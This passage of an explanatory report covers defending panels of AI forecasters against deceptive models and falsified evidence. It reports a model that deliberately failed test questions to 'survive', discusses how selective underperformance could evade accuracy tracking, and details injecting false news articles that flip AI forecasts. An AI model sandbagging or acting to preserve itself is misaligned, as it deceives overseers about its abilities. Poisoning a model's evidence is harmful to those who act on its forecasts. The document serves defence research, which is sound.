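On the general questions, the two methods that discard a group brought performance all the way back.

These two methods resemble trimming and have similar weaknesses. The final model had only three advisers, so sorting their answers into two groups always removes at least one, even if all three are honest. Sorting would probably remove the lone adviser who had read the inspection report. If two advisers told the same lie, it would remove the honest one. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences only against a single liar that did not adapt its answers to get past them.

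### Teams that talk it over

Deliberation can also have the opposite fault of ignoring everyone who stands out. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. The table shows the share of 100 problems the teams solved on each of five tests. The last column gives the share a team could solve by always following a member with the right answer.

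| Test | Team | Team told who knows most | Best single model | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams lost between 6% and 41% of their potential, but that loss is measured against the scores in the last column, which no real organizer can achieve. The teams did about as well as the best single model on four tests and clearly worse on the fifth. When told which member knew most about each problem, they beat the best single model on four tests, although some of these margins are small for 100 problems.

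The teams did much worse on exercises where one member had nearly all the relevant knowledge. In one, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one member had NASA's explanation of each item's value. The team's error was 79% larger than that member's, and telling the team who the expert was didn't help. Larger teams did worse. In the transcripts, the other members often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that did this more often had larger errors.

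The same habit of compromise limited the damage from sabotage. When one member received the worst possible ranking and tried to promote it, the team's result hardly changed. Like taking a mean, compromising treats an informed dissenter and a saboteur alike. The evidence on sabotage is limited, however. It comes from two ranking exercises with small, older models, and no honest member of those teams had special knowledge.

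The difference in setup probably explains why a liar did so much damage in Wolf's system and so little in these teams. Wolf's final model had to decide based on other models' arguments about a passage it couldn't see. In the teams, every member formed an opinion before the discussion, and the saboteur had one vote among several.

An organizer can copy the safer design by collecting each model's forecast before it sees the others', letting the models exchange evidence and revise, and then taking the median of the revised forecasts with one vote per developer. A supervisor can look up disputed facts for the panel without having the power to overrule it.

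### Models that are wrong on purpose

In the experiments above, researchers told the models to deceive or gave them wrong answers to defend. *OpenAI releases anti-scheming research results for AI models* describes a model whose own reasoning led it to underperform. It reasoned that it had to fail some test questions to keep its score below 50% and "survive", and it answered only four of the ten correctly. OpenAI also trained models to read and reason about rules against such scheming before acting, and covert actions became substantially less common.

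The model was taking a test, not forecasting, and failing test questions is far from giving false probabilities to influence a decision. But a model that can hold back on chosen questions could also hold back on a single subject. Unlike a patient liar, it would not have to wait for the right moment, because it could build up an excellent record by answering everything else as well as it can. That record would be a poor guide to its answers on the one subject.

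For example, suppose a model is right on 80% of ordinary yes/no questions but only 50% of those on the subject where it holds back. If five of its 100 past questions were on that subject, its expected accuracy over all 100 is 78.5% instead of 80%, while chance typically moves such a record by four points. If the organizer kept a separate record for that subject, she would need about 11 resolved questions before the expected gap from 80% was twice its standard error. If the model were right on 70% of those questions instead of 50%, she would need about 84.

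More runs of the same model wouldn't help, since they would probably hold back too. But an organizer can test a model in a way that rarely works on people. She can give one copy a question as part of a sensitive decision and another copy the same question as a routine exercise, and neither will have seen the other's version. If the forecasts differ in the same direction over many questions, the description is affecting the answers, and she can find this out before any of the events are decided. The test fails if the model recognizes that the exercise is a test, or if it lies about the subject however she describes the task.

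## What if the forecasters are honest but their evidence has been falsified?

A median protects a panel as long as fewer than half of its forecasts are wrong in the same direction. A false news story can make the median wrong even when every forecaster is honest, because everyone who reads the story may make the same mistake. The fake poll of August 2026 moved one market's price by only two cents, but in tests, AI forecasters have reacted much more strongly to false reports.

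Suppose only the eight honest members of the panel of ten make forecasts. All eight read a false report and believe it is genuine. A genuine report of this kind would be ten times as likely to appear if the event weren't going to happen as if it were. By Bayes' rule, each member divides their odds by ten. The member at 0.60 moves to 0.13, and the member at 0.90 moves to 0.47.

| Rule | Before the report | After the report |
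|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.750 | 0.257 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.764 | 0.244 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.750 | 0.234 |
| Median | 0.750 | 0.231 |

Two liars reporting 0.01 lowered the median only to 0.725, but with falsified evidence the median does slightly worse than the mean. Looking for outliers doesn't help, because the members' log-odds are exactly as close together as before. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 makes the forecast worse, lowering the median to 0.141.

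### How AI forecasters respond to a false article

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built three forecasting systems on two small open models and tested them on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. They gave the systems an archive of 17.4 million news articles and added false articles about each question. They counted how many forecasts crossed 0.5 to the side the false articles supported, out of those that started on the other side. The table shows the results for one system when the false articles supported "yes".

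| False articles | Forecasts that crossed 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 12% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

Five articles flipped 74% to 77% of forecasts toward "yes" across the three systems, and 62% to 65% toward "no" in the two systems that Lu and Zhang tested in that direction. Adding any articles at all causes some of these flips, since five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 30% of the first system's forecasts toward "yes".

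Five false articles raised the average forecast by about 21 percentage points whether their labels named a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the archive's most common outlets. Such labels can affect models' answers, however. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts, and most preferred a government or newspaper source to a social media user. But showing the social media version twice reversed that preference, even when both copies came from the same user.

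Lu and Zhang's systems were weak forecasters. The one in the table had a Brier score of 0.250 without any false articles, the same as always forecasting 50%. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five much stronger models from five companies on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 from prediction markets. After the models read a single false article, 82% of the stock forecasts that had disagreed with the article switched to agree with it, as did 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie reran the stock questions without the article, only 17% switched.

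A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for the false one. On the prediction-market questions, forecasts switched more often for politics (88%) and economics (83%) than for sports (51%).

The models could not check events that happened after their training. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was false, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones.

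Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions: Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which Stadie helped develop, and an xAI system that uses Grok. On stock questions, a simple system that searched once found the false article in 17% of runs. The two rebuilt systems, which search much more widely, found it in 88% and 90%. The next table shows how often opposing forecasts switched when each system searched for itself.

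| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| xAI's system | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

Averaging many runs gave little protection. In a test where all ten of the AIA Forecaster's agents received the false article, a single agent changed its decision in 39% of cases and the combined forecast changed in 34%. The supervisor that reviews the agents' work noted in 29% of runs that the story had only one source or didn't appear elsewhere, but it rarely overruled the agents. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor intervened in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those interventions moved the forecast toward the false article.

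### Why average accuracy hides the harm

An organizer who monitors her forecasters' accuracy may not notice any of this. The table shows how often forecasts on Zhang and Stadie's stock questions got the direction right.

| | No false article | With the false article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the right way (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| Article pointed the wrong way (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
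| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction before anyone knew the outcome, so was right about half the time. The forecasters were also right about half the time, so following the attacker barely changed their average. Someone who acted on the forecasts would make about as many good decisions as before, but the attacker would be choosing them. Track-record weighting wouldn't help, because the misled forecasters' records look no worse than anyone else's.

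The average can even improve. When Lu and Zhang's false articles pushed forecasts toward "no", the first system's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. It had been giving an average probability of 0.49 to events that happened only 15% of the time, so almost anything that lowered its forecasts would have helped.

This can hide serious harm. Suppose every forecast falls from 0.49 to 0.39, about the average shift in that test. If 15% of the events happen, the average Brier score improves from 0.243 to 0.185, but the score for the events that do happen worsens from 0.26 to 0.37. If those events are dam failures or epidemics, the organizer sees a better average score even though her forecasts give less warning of every disaster that occurs.

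### Forecasting from separate evidence

A median can protect against false evidence if each forecast uses different evidence, because one false article then corrupts only one forecast. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their system divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. It answered 71% of one set of questions correctly. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that its answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in a limited number of passages. They point out that no method can succeed unless useful genuine passages outnumber false ones.

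Suppose seven forecasters each read a different article. If all the articles are genuine, their forecasts are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Anyone who reads a false article forecasts 0.10 instead. The table assumes the worst case, in which the false articles go to the forecasters who would have given the highest forecasts.

| False articles | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
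| 1 | 0.636 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.10 |

With up to three false articles, the median stays within the range of the forecasts from genuine evidence. With four, it can fall outside that range. If all seven members had read all seven articles, one false article could have misled them all.

Lu and Zhang tested this by having a model make a separate forecast from each article and one from no article, about seven in all, and taking the median. A single false article flipped 18% of forecasts, compared with 56% without this separation. The 18% is close to the 12% or 13% that flip by chance. When five false articles made up a majority of the evidence, they flipped 52% of forecasts, compared with 74% without the separation.

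When the evidence is separated, the forecasters can't combine the clues, just as the two doctors couldn't when each had seen only one test. Lu and Zhang found that separation improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 when there was no attack, but this is weak evidence that separation doesn't reduce accuracy. The same model scored 0.159 without reading any news, because its forecasts tended to rise with each article it read, whatever the article said. A forecaster that uses news well would have more accuracy to lose from separation.

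Separation also conflicts with the advice to let panel members share their evidence. But if they share it, a forged inspection report can spread as easily as a genuine one. An organizer can get some of the benefits of both separation and sharing by collecting forecasts before and after the members share what they know. If one document moves the median from 0.75 to 0.20, she knows to check that document.

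She can also protect against false evidence and liars together. Suppose she gives the first source to three forecasters, the second to three others and the third to the last three. She takes the median within each group, then the median of the three results. A single false source can't move the final result outside the range of the other two groups' medians. Three liars can't control it either, because they would need two members in each of two groups. An ordinary median of all nine forecasts would withstand four liars.

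### What filtering and partitioning cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two defenses on the stock questions. In the first, a model discarded every passage it judged to be false. With this filter, 23% of opposing forecasts switched, down from 74%. In the second, they divided the news archive into eight parts, ran one forecast from each part and took the median. When only one of the eight runs had access to the false article, 14% of opposing forecasts switched, compared with 82% when all eight did.

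Partitioning worked less well against several false articles. With four in the archive, 38% of opposing forecasts switched, about the same as with an ordinary median of eight runs (33%). Using both defenses lowered the share to 11%, close to the 9% that switch by chance, but a larger attack designed to get past both raised it to 18%.

Both defenses also affect forecasts when nobody is attacking. The table counts a decision as changed if the forecast moves between "up", "down" and "too small to act on".

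| Defense | Genuine passages discarded | Decisions changed with no attack | Decisions changed by a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 34% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioning | None | 21% | 9% |
| Both | 39% | 29% | 9% |

Filtering alone discarded 47% of genuine articles that brought fresh news, the ones a forecaster most needs. If one passage in a thousand is false, a filter with these error rates removes it along with about 340 genuine ones. Partitioning discards nothing, but it weakened the response to genuine fresh news by about a third.

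Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from either defense, though their test was too small to detect a difference of a few points. Using both takes 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. Partitioning also requires control of the archive, so a system that searches the open web can only filter.

### Counting sources instead of forecasters

Separate forecasts don't protect a panel if most of its articles repeat the same false story. In the example with five false articles among seven, the median forecast is 0.10. If all five come from one origin and the organizer gives each origin one vote, the forecasts become 0.10, 0.60 and 0.65, and the median rises to 0.60.

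For this to work, she has to trace each report back to the evidence behind it, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the evidence root. Two websites that publish the same press release share a root, as do an original report and a paraphrase that adds no new reporting. Likewise, ten forecasters who have all read the same report are giving opinions about one piece of evidence.

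Ordinary news contains many such copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 articles and found that at least 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the copying was legitimate. For example, newspapers printed the same news agency story or shared articles with others under the same owner.

Some models treat these copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried identical reports instead of one outlet carrying a single report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims, up from 6%, and another, phi4, accepted 90%, up from 21%. Telling these two models that all the reports came from one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to that warning, but then accepted none of the claims, including the true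 ones.

Simple counting rules also did badly in their simulation, in which each false claim had one origin and ten copies. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every false claim but only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring two apparently separate sources let in false claims whenever the software that looked for copies missed one, because a missed copy looked like a second source. The software caught each copy 92% of the time, so it missed at least one of the ten for 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, of the false claims. The two-source rule also rejected half of the true claims, because half had only one source.

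A better method removed the copies it could detect and let a model judge what was left. Across four models, the share of false claims accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

### Finding out which reports share a source

Mistakes in grouping reports can give evidence too much weight or too little. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the text the same and changed only how they divided it into records. Splitting one source into four records increased its influence on a model's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. Liu and colleagues also prove that software can't always recover the right grouping from the text. For example, two identical quotations may come from two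 reporters at the same press conference or from one reporter copying the other.

Automatic checks for copying miss many ordinary cases. One test by Metales and colleagues measures how many of the names, dates and figures in a report are new. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports as copies, but it also flagged just 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source.

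Models can make good use of provenance if someone establishes it for them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, told models where each report came from. When a second person passed on the same observation, one Qwen model's choices changed by 5.7 percentage points. A second, separate observation changed them by a further 58.7 points. That further change was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 points for GPT-6 Sol.

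It helps to tell forecasters outright what the sourcing implies about a claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages that supported a claim but all traced back to one unreliable origin. Seven of the models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%. The worst performer, GPT-4o mini, still made this mistake on 22 of 30 claims when given a map of which page cited which. When it was also told what the map implied about the claim's support, it never made the mistake. An organizer can therefore have one careful person or model trace the sources, then give the whole panel the resulting conclusion along with the evidence.

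Knowing who published an article helps only if nobody can forge the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang tried limiting their archive to its 2,000 most common publishers. This blocked false articles from unknown websites without reducing accuracy, but they warn that the method depends on reliable proof of origin, such as digitally signed news feeds or verified web domains. Even then, a trusted newspaper can repeat a false story in good faith.

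None of these methods detects separate sources that have secretly agreed to tell the same lie. Metales and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. Requiring a second source also delays the response to a true story that only one reporter has found. If a warning is urgent, the organizer may have to act on a single source or send someone to inspect the bridge.
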